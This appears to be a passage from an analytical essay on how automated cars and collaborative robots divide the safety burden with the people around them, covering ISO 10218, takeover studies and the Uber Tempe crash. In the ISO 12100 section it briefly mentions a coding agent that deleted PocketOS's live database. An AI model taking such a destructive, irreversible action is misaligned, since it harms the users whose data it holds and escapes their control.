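With two drivers, the score depends on what both of them do. A worst-case filter makes the agent offset the most dangerous action available to the other driver. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, divide the work instead. If $R$ is the total correction needed at a given moment, each driver $i$ must contribute

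$$c_i \ge \frac{R}{2} + \gamma_i, \qquad \text{where } \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 \ge 0$$

The adjustment $\gamma_i$ is positive for a driver who should do more than half and negative for one who may do less. Adding the two drivers' inequalities gives $c_1 + c_2 \ge R$, so together they do enough. The safety proof is little more than this addition, and it fails if either driver contributes less than their share.

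Two cars approach each other head-on on a single-track road. They are 50 metres apart and each is travelling at 10 m/s, so the gap closes at 20 m/s. To stop before they touch, they need combined braking of $20^2/(2 \times 50) = 4$ m/s². If they split this equally, each brakes at 2 m/s² and they stop nose to nose. In a second case, one car is automated and the other car's driver, who is looking at a phone, does nothing.

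| Automated car brakes at | Left to the other driver | Impact speed if the other driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 62 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 51 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 36 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 0 | 36 km/h |

With the equal split, the automated car meets all of the formula's requirements and still crashes at 51 km/h. Taking on the whole burden reduces the impact but doesn't prevent it, because the other car can still hit the automated car after it has stopped.

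A real filter recalculates many times a second, so the automated car would brake harder as the gap closed. If it always did half of what was needed at that moment, it would be braking at 8 m/s² by the end and would stop about three metres short of the other car, which would still hit it at 36 km/h. The automated car would have taken over much of the other driver's share, but late, and only if the road had enough grip.

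Teams of robots can avoid this problem if one system controls them all, but human drivers have no such system. In *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026), a central planner makes at least one robot responsible for preventing each possible collision. This guarantees that the robots won't collide as long as the responsible robot never underestimates how hard its neighbour is accelerating towards it.

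A road user may also be unable to provide an equal share. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) limits each robot's share to what it can physically do. If the other car on the single-track road were on ice and could brake at only 1 m/s², the automated car would have to plan to supply the remaining 3 m/s².

### Learning the shares from recorded driving

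Cosner and colleagues wanted each driver's share of the safety burden to change with the situation, as it does between human drivers. They trained a neural network on recorded traffic from Boston's Seaport district, using an image of each scene and the cars' relative positions and speeds.

A recording doesn't show why a driver slowed down. Someone who brakes may be avoiding a collision or looking for a parking space. The training method therefore searches for the strictest shares still broadly consistent with what the drivers did, so it attributes as much care to them as their behaviour allows.

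The resulting shares of responsibility look sensible. The network assigns a car more responsibility when it is behind another than when it is in front, and assigns more to a car waiting at a junction than to one already crossing.

The researchers then tested three versions of the safety filter in 120 simulated scenes, each lasting ten seconds. They added 1 m/s² to the automated car's planned acceleration to make it drive more aggressively, so that the filter had something to correct.

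| | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that breaks the filter's limit | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The worst-case filter would have forbidden 44% of what the human drivers did. It also covered about 6% less distance than the other two and spent more than twice as long off the road.

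The case for learned shares over an even split is much weaker. The difference in safety violations is one run in 120 against three, which could easily be luck. The model also left out pedestrians, who are most at risk if a car overestimates their share.

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, measure a driver's share by how far the driver departs from what they wanted to do. They model two drivers as if they jointly minimized

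$$\gamma_1 (u_1 - u_1^{\text{want}})^2 + \gamma_2 (u_2 - u_2^{\text{want}})^2$$

while respecting the barrier function's limit. Here $u$ is what a driver does and $u^{\text{want}}$ is what they would do on an empty road. The weight $\gamma$ acts as a price on inconveniencing that driver, so a high value means a small share, the reverse of Cosner's convention. On the single-track road, where both drivers would like to keep their speed, prices of 0.25 and 0.75 make the first car brake at 3 m/s² and the second at 1.

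The method infers the weights people place on different outcomes from their recorded actions. It recovered the correct weights from artificial data in which the researchers had set them. They then applied it to driving-simulator recordings of pairs of people who had to swap lanes within a short distance.

When one car started behind but was going faster, it overtook and the slower driver gave way, so the model gave the faster car the smaller share of the burden. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, either might go first, and the model split the burden equally in every position, an average that may not describe any of the pairs.

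The answers also depend on a formula that the researchers wrote by hand to guess what the drivers wanted. If the formula assumes that everyone wants to go fast, someone who likes driving slowly will appear to be making sacrifices for others.

*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* addresses the averaging problem by predicting a range of possible splits of responsibility. The researchers trained their model on about 30,000 data points from five minutes of drone recordings of one junction. Nobody can observe a share of responsibility directly, so they checked whether the predicted shares led to good forecasts of the cars' positions over the next second.

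| Method | Average error | Forecasts that were off by more than 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that everyone drives as they wish | 0.41 m | 49% |
| Predict shares, then movements (five versions) | 0.18–0.22 m | 9–10% |
| Predict movements directly | 0.14 m | 1.3% |

The shares carry some information, since the forecasts were more accurate than forecasts that assume drivers ignore each other. But of the five versions, the two with the lowest average errors had learned to give every driver the same share in every scene. Most cars in the recordings were travelling at a steady speed, so a model could forecast them well without learning anything about who gives way. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the shares are right.

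### Whether an agent may rely on the care it observes

Even perfect measurements of how much care people take would not be enough for a developer to decide how much care an agent may leave to them.

In the lane-swapping experiment, slower drivers gave way to faster ones, so the model assigned the slower drivers more of the burden. An automated car that took its share from this model could reduce its own burden by speeding up, and drivers who were already careful would have to be even more careful. If developers later retrained the model on traffic in which people took this extra care around automated cars, it would assign those people an even larger share. None of the three studies could have detected this feedback loop, because none deployed its model on a real road.

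Fixed rules have the same weakness if their numbers come straight from recordings. If a developer adopted the braking limit of 2.0 m/s² that Certad and colleagues took from their campus footage, the automated car in the earlier example could follow 1.5 metres behind another car at 72 km/h. (The RSS formula assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear one, so this figure comes from comparing their speeds directly.) Drivers on that campus probably braked gently because nothing forced them to brake harder, and an automated car 1.5 metres behind them would be relying on that to continue.

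A defender of learned shares can reply that driving is largely a matter of convention, so what people do is evidence of what they accept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves write that reasonable care must follow social norms, which change over time and which courts gradually clarify.

This reply is good where practice matches principle, as with the expectation that the driver behind keeps a safe distance. It is much less convincing for drivers who give way to a faster car, because they may make room for a reckless driver only to avoid a crash, without approving of the driving.

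Ignoring data on how people behave doesn't make a split of the safety burden fair. An even split also assumes something about people, and it can require more of them than they can do. In the Caltech dining hall, the planner that did not account for any help from people was the more dangerous one to be near. Data can also show that people do less than a rule assumes, which a developer needs to know.

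These replies justify using data, but not using it to give people more work. A rule should set the most that an agent may leave to others, and data should only lower that maximum. Suppose a rule for the single-track road lets the automated car leave half of the braking, or 2 m/s², to the other driver. If recordings suggest that drivers there usually contribute 3 m/s², the car still does 2, but if they suggest only 1, the car does 3. The car then gains nothing by driving aggressively, because other people's caution can't reduce its share of the braking.

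The maximum should also fall when a particular driver shows no sign of reacting. Similarly, under the legal principle of trust in traffic, drivers lose protection when they can see that someone else is about to break the rules.

The typical driver's behaviour is a poor guide to how much care an agent can safely expect. If drivers contribute 3 m/s² on average but one in a hundred contributes nothing, the average does not reveal the driver most likely to crash. A model that predicts a range of shares is more useful, because the agent can plan around the low end. Cosner and colleagues looked for shares that drivers consistently met, but the recorded drivers still broke the learned limits in 9.5% of the validation data. Most of those lapses were presumably harmless, but an agent relying on the learned shares would often have expected care that people did not take.

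All three driving datasets also record people interacting with other people. Pedestrians who learn that automated cars always stop may step out in front of them more often, and drivers may cut in more readily. Others may keep well clear of a car they don't trust. A developer who measures people's care before launch would have to measure it again once the cars were common.

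## How collaborative robots allow for the people beside them

The standards for industrial machines mostly avoid leaving workers with much of the safety burden. Designers who follow them assume that a worker may walk straight towards a moving robot without looking. The standards take this approach even though employers have far more control over people in a factory than anyone has over people on a road. Employers choose who works beside a robot, train them and can discipline them.

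### Design first, warnings last

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, sets out three steps for a designer to take in order. First, the designer removes or reduces the hazard, for example by choosing a lighter arm with rounded edges. If a risk remains, the designer adds guards, or sensors that stop the machine. Finally, the designer informs people about any remaining risk through signs, warnings and instructions. Training and protective equipment, which the employer usually provides, come after all three steps.

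The order reflects how often each kind of measure fails. A light arm stays light even if nobody is paying attention. A guard can break, or somebody can take it off. An instruction works only if the worker reads, remembers and follows it every time.

The same steps can be applied to a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database:

| Step | Robot arm | Coding agent | Left to the person |
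|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Use an arm too light and slow to injure anyone | Give the agent no access to live data | Almost nothing |
| Guard against it | Stop the arm when somebody comes close | Hold every deletion for a day | Leave the safeguard switched on |
| Inform and train | Put up a sign: "Keep hands clear" | Warn users that the agent can delete data | Notice the danger and act in time, every time |

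A designer can't skip to the bottom row just because a sign is cheaper than a sensor. Workers should bear only the burdens that remain after reasonable design and guarding. Ford's instruction to watch the road and the driver monitor's warnings both belong in the bottom row, since they needed the driver to respond.

ISO 12100 also requires designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the designer did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. People get careless, take shortcuts, act on reflex when something goes wrong and feel pressure to keep production moving. If a part jams, somebody will eventually reach in to free it while the robot is still running, and the designer has to plan for that even if the manual forbids it.

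*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. It finds that the first part, for robot manufacturers, now explicitly includes foreseeable misuse in its scope. The second part, for integrators, the companies that build robots into working cells, covers misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator" (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). That wording leaves a gap, because an integrator who visits during the day may not foresee how the night shift might misuse a robot to meet its targets.

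A badly placed safeguard can also encourage misuse. If a robot stops whenever someone walks past on the way to the canteen, workers have a good reason to tape over the sensor.

### Which text applies now

For nearly a decade, integrators had to combine ISO 10218 with ISO/TS 15066, a separate 2016 technical specification that explained how robots and people could share a space. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 absorbed most of that specification, according to BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of the standard. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) still lists the old specification as current, though due for revision, so readers can easily mistake it for the latest rules. Anyone building a new cell should start from ISO 10218-2:2025.

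The new text treats the two main methods for sharing space differently. It puts the formulas for keeping robots and people apart in a binding annex, but the limits on how hard a robot may press or hit someone in one that is only informative. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the main text refers to these limits, which makes them hard to ignore. Integrators must now also measure the forces and pressures of contact.

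The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot". BSI explains that only an application can be shown to be collaborative, because safety depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, the robot-safety expert Nelson Shea says that a force-limited robot handling a knife still needs proper guarding.

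### Stopping before contact

The first method is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops so that it is never moving dangerously when somebody reaches it. The required gap, called the protective separation distance, is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_rT_r + B + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the worker's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the worker. The system takes $T_r$ to react and the robot then takes $T_s$ to stop, covering a braking distance $B$. The last term, $C$, allows for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it.

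Suppose the worker approaches at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. With 0.3 metres for intrusion and measurement error, the distance in metres is

$$1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19$$

More than half of this distance, 0.64 metres, allows for the worker's movement. If the designer assumed the worker would stand still, the distance would fall to 0.55 metres, and the cell could be much smaller or the robot much faster.

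The standard doesn't allow this reduction, because a worker who is standing still now may move before the robot has stopped. Suppose the robot starts to react at 0.55 metres, as the worker sets off towards it at 1.6 m/s. Even if the whole 0.3-metre allowance is unnecessary, they meet about 0.22 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 0.6 m/s. The worker has no time to correct the mistake. A system may use its measurements of people's speed, but it must still allow for the worker speeding up or changing direction in whichever way closes the distance fastest.

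This calculation resembles the one for following distance between cars, but a robot arm can usually stop completely with little harm beyond lost production. Pessimistic assumptions about people are therefore much more practical for a robot arm than for a car on a motorway.

The assumption still has limits. The speeds come from another standard, ISO 13855, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives them as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for reaching with a hand or arm. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) states that ISO 13855 does not consider running, jumping or falling. The table shows how much the choice of speed matters in the example, assuming the robot always brakes at the same rate.

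| What the designer assumes | Robot speed | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| The worker stands still | 1 m/s | 0.55 m |
| The worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.19 m |
| The worker reaches towards it at 2 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.35 m |
| The worker runs towards it at 4 m/s | 1 m/s | 2.15 m |
| The worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m |

The last row shows an acceptable way to save space. Halving the robot's speed cuts the distance by a third and requires nothing more of the worker.

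A small workspace is a weak reason to assume that people will move slowly, because they can still move their hands quickly in it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 m/s for this reason, yet describes its separation distance as conservative. Using 2 m/s for a reaching hand would add about 28 centimetres to that distance.

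### Making contact survivable

The second method, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard. The limits cover 29 regions of the body and are based on the threshold of pain. Separate limits apply to a brief knock, where the body part can move away, and to clamping, where it is trapped against something.

A simple model treats the body part as a spring. In *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025), the robot may make contact as long as the energy it transfers stays below a limit for that body region. This gives a maximum speed of

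$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}}$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the largest allowed force, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

Suppose a hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, and a robot has an effective mass of 10 kg. If the limit for a brief knock is 280 N, the robot may move at up to about 1.4 m/s. A hand pinned against a table can't recoil, so it behaves like a very heavy object. With a limit of 140 N for clamping, the maximum speed falls to about 0.16 m/s. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing after contact.

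The robot arm described earlier, moving at 1 m/s towards a hand 30 centimetres away, would therefore be acceptable if the hand were free to move, but about six times too fast if the hand were trapped. The worker has no time to react, so the hand's safety depends on whether the designer left a gap behind it.

Force limiting depends less on predicting what people will do than separation monitoring does, but it can make a robot very slow. Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation monitoring or ordinary fencing will often remain the better choice for fast work. The new standard also calls for a specific risk assessment of contact with the face or head.

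### Watching where workers go

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. The team, from the Fraunhofer research institute in Stuttgart, wanted to know how much room workers use in practice.

Cameras in two working cells at two companies recorded people's positions over several production shifts. Software located each person's body, projected it onto the floor plan and classified the person as working with the cell or passing by. In both cells, workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone.

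The researchers kept the assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s rather than conclude that workers could be trusted to stay in that area. They looked for a better compromise between the robot's speed and the size of the zone where a person's presence stops it. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep setting off the sensor. Shrinking the zone reduces the number of stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. In the worked example above, cutting the distance by 18% would require slowing the robot from 1 m/s to about 0.75 m/s.

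For one cell, the method cut the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, also about 18%. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Two cells are a small sample, and confidentiality agreements kept much of the data private, so the 9% may not carry over to other factories.

The safety argument is stronger than the productivity figure because it doesn't depend on the recordings being representative. If the recordings misrepresent where people walk, the zone will be badly chosen but still large enough for the robot to stop in time, provided the safety engineer has checked the calculation. As with recorded traffic, a few recorded shifts can show that people often cut through a corner of the zone, but not that nobody will ever stumble into the robot.

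The data provide little information about accidents or how workers react when a robot comes close. A map of where people stand doesn't show whether a worker keeps away because she is careful or because she has no reason to go nearer.

### Using predictions to regain speed

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue that robots stop far too often when they assume a worker approaches at a constant speed. Their controller instead measures the worker's position, speed and acceleration, and predicts how close the robot and worker would get if the robot braked now. It assumes that the worker's acceleration stays constant while the robot stops, and repeats the calculation 500 times a second.

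They tested three controllers in simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, or just over four hours, using the same recordings of human movement.

| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard separation monitoring | 41 | 100% |
| Prediction, free to swerve | 994 | 63% |
| Prediction, kept close to its path | 789 | 93% |

The nineteenfold difference in laps may be suspiciously large. On average, the standard controller ran at 15% of its planned speed and the path-keeping one at 81%, which would explain only a fivefold difference. The freest controller completed the most laps partly by swerving into the operator's workspace, which is not an improvement for the operator.

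A more basic problem with using recordings is that the recorded people could not respond to the robot, so the simulations can't show whether workers would step back from a faster robot, get used to it or start taking more risks.

The team also ran the path-keeping controller on a real arm with live tracking of a person. At times the robot was still moving towards the person after the calculated gap had fallen below the minimum, because the person had moved faster than the controller predicted and the motors could not reverse the arm immediately. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the allowance for error, which would lose some of the speed gained. They conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee evidently depends on people accelerating as predicted and on the robot being able to respond.

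*Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction in a less risky way. The robot learns which tasks tend to bring it close to the worker and trigger a slowdown, then picks a different task when it can. If the worker is about to fill the boxes on the left table, the robot might pack on the right. The existing safety system still slows the robot whenever someone comes near, so a wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't make the worker less safe.

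A factory can adopt this kind of prediction on fairly weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to replace the 1.6 m/s assumption with a prediction, because a wrong prediction can then injure someone.

### What the worker still has to do

During normal work, a worker beside a well-designed cell doesn't have to watch the robot or get out of its way, but still has some duties.

Workers must not run at the robot or tamper with its sensors. ISO 13855 leaves out both running and falling. It is reasonable to ask workers not to run, but it makes little sense to ask them not to fall, because people don't choose to fall. If a floor is often wet, the designer needs a larger margin or a fence rather than a rule against slipping.

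If a person can stand completely inside the protected area, whoever restarts the robot after a stop may not see them, so ISO requires extra measures against an unexpected restart. Unless sensors cover the inside of the area, the restart button must be out of reach from within it, so that nobody can start the robot while standing beside it. The person outside should still check the area before restarting the robot, but safety no longer depends entirely on that check.

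Technicians who program and repair robots carry more of the burden, because they sometimes have to work inside the guards. For some of this work, they hold a three-position switch. The robot can move only while they hold the switch in the middle position, and it stops if they let go or squeeze hard. A frightened person may do either. This is a good model for corrective actions that have to be left to a person, because it works with reflexes the person already has.

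The employer has to keep using the cell under the conditions it was designed for. Hartmann and colleagues report that the instruction handbook must now include details such as stopping distances and the number of people a separation system is designed for. These details help only if somebody checks them when the employer adds a second operator or fits a heavier gripper.

### Robots among untrained people

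These arrangements depend on who can enter the factory as well as on the robot. ISO 10218-2 excludes consumer products and places open to the public, and BSI describes the people the standard covers as working adults. ISO 13855 applies to people aged 14 and over. A home may contain young children, pets and visitors who have never seen the robot.

If a child runs at 3 m/s towards the robot from the worked example, the required distance grows from 1.19 to 1.75 metres. Slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s reduces it to 0.86 metres, which is still a lot in a narrow kitchen. A household robot that relied on separation would spend much of its time stopped. Household robots would have to rely more on force limits, but limits written for working adults can't simply be applied to a small child's head.

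A sensor at the edge of a cell normally guards a machine that stays in place, but a humanoid can walk towards the edge while a person approaches from the other side. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that the gap between them then closes at their combined speed. The robot's stopping time also varies with its balance and where it is in its stride, so the designer has to use the longest measured time.

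The order of protective measures still makes sense in a home, but the last step is much weaker because no employer trains the family or enforces the rules, and guests won't have read the manual. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal-care robots. The standard addresses harm to people and, where relevant, to pets and property, under intended or reasonably foreseeable use, and in a home that use includes a child hanging from the robot's arm.

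Distance and force don't capture every household danger either. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot moving a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never touches the pitcher or a person, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. Stopping the arm may also be unsafe if the robot is holding a hot drink.

To avoid such accidents, the robot has to understand the scene. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that worked out safety rules from camera images. Its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a safety boundary in the wrong place, not from crossing a correctly placed one.

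If the robot can't tell whether the cord is caught, they suggest that it look from another angle or ask the user. It should look again first, since that leaves nothing to the user. If that fails, it should ask "Is the cord caught on the pitcher?" rather than "Is it safe to move the lamp?", because someone with no training can answer the first question by looking.

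## Whether drivers step in when the car needs them

Designers of robot cells plan for a worker who does nothing to protect herself, but designers of systems like BlueCruise and Autopilot assume that a driver will keep watching while the car steers and controls its speed, notice when something goes wrong and take over in time. Researchers have been testing this assumption for more than twenty years.

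### Why better automation makes a worse supervisor

The problem is older than automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers often automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

Those leftover tasks are hard for someone who is only watching. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. People also need time to understand a situation. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a driver looking up from a phone may have two seconds. Skills fade without practice, but the operator has to take over when something is already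 wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

All of this gets worse as the automation improves, because the driver has less to do and sees fewer failures. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 90% of them. One mistake gets through every 10,000 miles. A software update then reduces mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only half. One now gets through every 20,000 miles, so the car is only twice as safe even though it makes a tenth as many mistakes. If the driver stops watching altogether, the car is no safer than it was before the update.

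Bainbridge's argument implies that the driver's catch rate (the fraction of dangerous mistakes the driver stops) will fall, but not by how much. Experiments have to measure that.

She also doubted the obvious remedies. An alarm can monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Staging extra failures to keep people alert teaches them to distrust the machine. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. That is a problem for cars, which people can buy and drive home the same day.

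Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Many driving hazards unfold that quickly.

### How long drivers take to respond

Most experiments measure takeover time, which runs from the moment the car asks for help, or a hazard appears, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

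The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so those drivers were probably in no hurry. Comparisons within studies show what else makes a difference:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver has more time available | 1.35 s slower |
| The driver is holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| The driver is doing a visual task hands-free | 0.29 s slower |
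| The car asks the driver to take over | 0.58 s faster |
| The driver has already taken over once in the experiment | 1.00 s faster |

In the last row, drivers who have just practised a takeover are a second faster. On real roads, an owner whose car drives well may go months without an urgent takeover, and so may not have that advantage.

The standard deviation across the 520 averages was 1.45 seconds, which measures differences between groups. Individual drivers also vary within each group. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that a minority of drivers take much longer than average.

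In one study that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took over in 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, as response times often do, half would take over within 4 seconds, one in twenty would take nearly 8, and one in a hundred would take more than 10. If the car allowed only the average time, about four in ten would not take over in time. The takeover in that study wasn't urgent, so some drivers could perhaps have gone faster, but a rushed driver may steer or brake badly.

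Liang and colleagues propose giving each driver a time budget equal to their predicted takeover time plus a buffer. More time improves the outcome up to a point, but with too much, drivers may treat the request as a false alarm and ignore it. The proposal is sensible for events the car can predict, such as the end of a mapped motorway, but a car that first detects a stopped lorry three seconds away can't give a driver eight seconds to take over.

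A bigger problem with applying these averages to cars like the one in San Antonio is that they mostly measure how fast people respond to an alarm, whereas a supervising driver may also have to notice that the car has missed something. In 486 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected, the car asked the driver to take over. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so an average can easily leave out the most dangerous drivers.

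### Watching the road and still crashing

The three test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), which involved 106 drivers, come closer to testing the supervisor's job. Drivers followed another vehicle for 30 minutes with near-perfect driving assistance. That vehicle then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. The assistance did not react, so the driver had to step in.

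The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object.

These drivers had done what a manual would tell them to. They could see the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, and by the time they realized it wouldn't, they had run out of room. Of the four steps (notice, understand, decide and do), they managed the first but failed at the second.

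The 28% is a rough figure because the study had only 76 drivers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. People on a test track may also assume that the researchers will keep them safe, and some drivers might reasonably choose to run over a garbage bag. But every driver faced the same hazard, so the researchers could count how many failed, which they can't do from crash records. Even 19% would be a very high failure rate for a safeguard that is supposed to catch whatever the car misses.

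In related experiments, the crash rate fell to zero when an automated car issued a request for drivers to take over before the same event. An explicit request makes it clear that the driver has to act. But the car must detect the problem to issue the request, and a car that can detect a stopped vehicle in time can usually also brake for it.

Some at-risk drivers may be identifiable in advance. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examined how 54 of the same participants behaved in the half hour before the hazard, to predict who would crash. A car that could make this prediction reliably could switch the assistance off early or keep a longer gap.

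Automated steering also makes drivers handle the car worse once they take over. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* says that when people steer for themselves, their gaze guides their hands, and that automated steering breaks this link. It cites an experiment in which drivers avoiding an obstacle were less stable after taking over from automated steering than when they had been driving all along.

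### Takeovers in ordinary traffic

Drivers often step in on real roads. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. They looked closely at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off.

The main measure was time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

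This is less alarming than it sounds, because time to collision can keep falling even when a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. The driver can avoid a crash by slowing at 1.25 m/s² relative to the car ahead, but the time to collision will fall at first unless that relative braking exceeds 2.5 m/s² (the closing speed squared, divided by the gap). If the driver brakes at a steady 2 m/s², the car slows in plenty of time, but the time to collision still falls for about a second.

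So the 78.5% shows that danger often peaks after the driver has taken control, not that drivers responded badly. It is still a good reason for the car to keep helping. Wang and Zhou suggest that, as the driver brakes harder, collision-avoidance systems keep checking whether the braking is enough.

They also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the recorded sensor data appeared to miss the vehicle, show it late or not match the video. The drivers caught these silent failures, which the laboratory studies mostly leave out.

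But the dataset contains only takeovers that happened. A driver who looked at a phone and hit the car in front without touching the controls would not appear in it, so nobody can use it to calculate how often drivers step in when they need to. Many of the recordings also came from volunteers using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and these enthusiasts may understand their cars better than most owners do.

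### Six seconds in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe shows what can happen when engineers build software that assumes the driver will step in. The car was a modified Volvo with a test system that handled all the driving on a mapped route. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's crash report includes a detailed timeline from the car's data and cameras.

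| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
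| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |
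| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

Uber added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at high speed for much the same reason. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla driver describes the car braking from 80 mph to about 40 on a clear interstate. The driver then stopped using the system for roughly a month.

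Whenever avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very sudden increase in braking, the Uber software waited one second. The wait gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The operator was the main protection in such an emergency, but the software did not alert her when the wait began. During that second, the car travelled about 19 metres.

After the delay, the car would brake as hard as permitted if that could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The car was therefore designed not to brake hard when a collision was coming and every reduction in speed mattered. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person needs to start moving.

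Like the software, the operator was unprepared. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television programme. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that night, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

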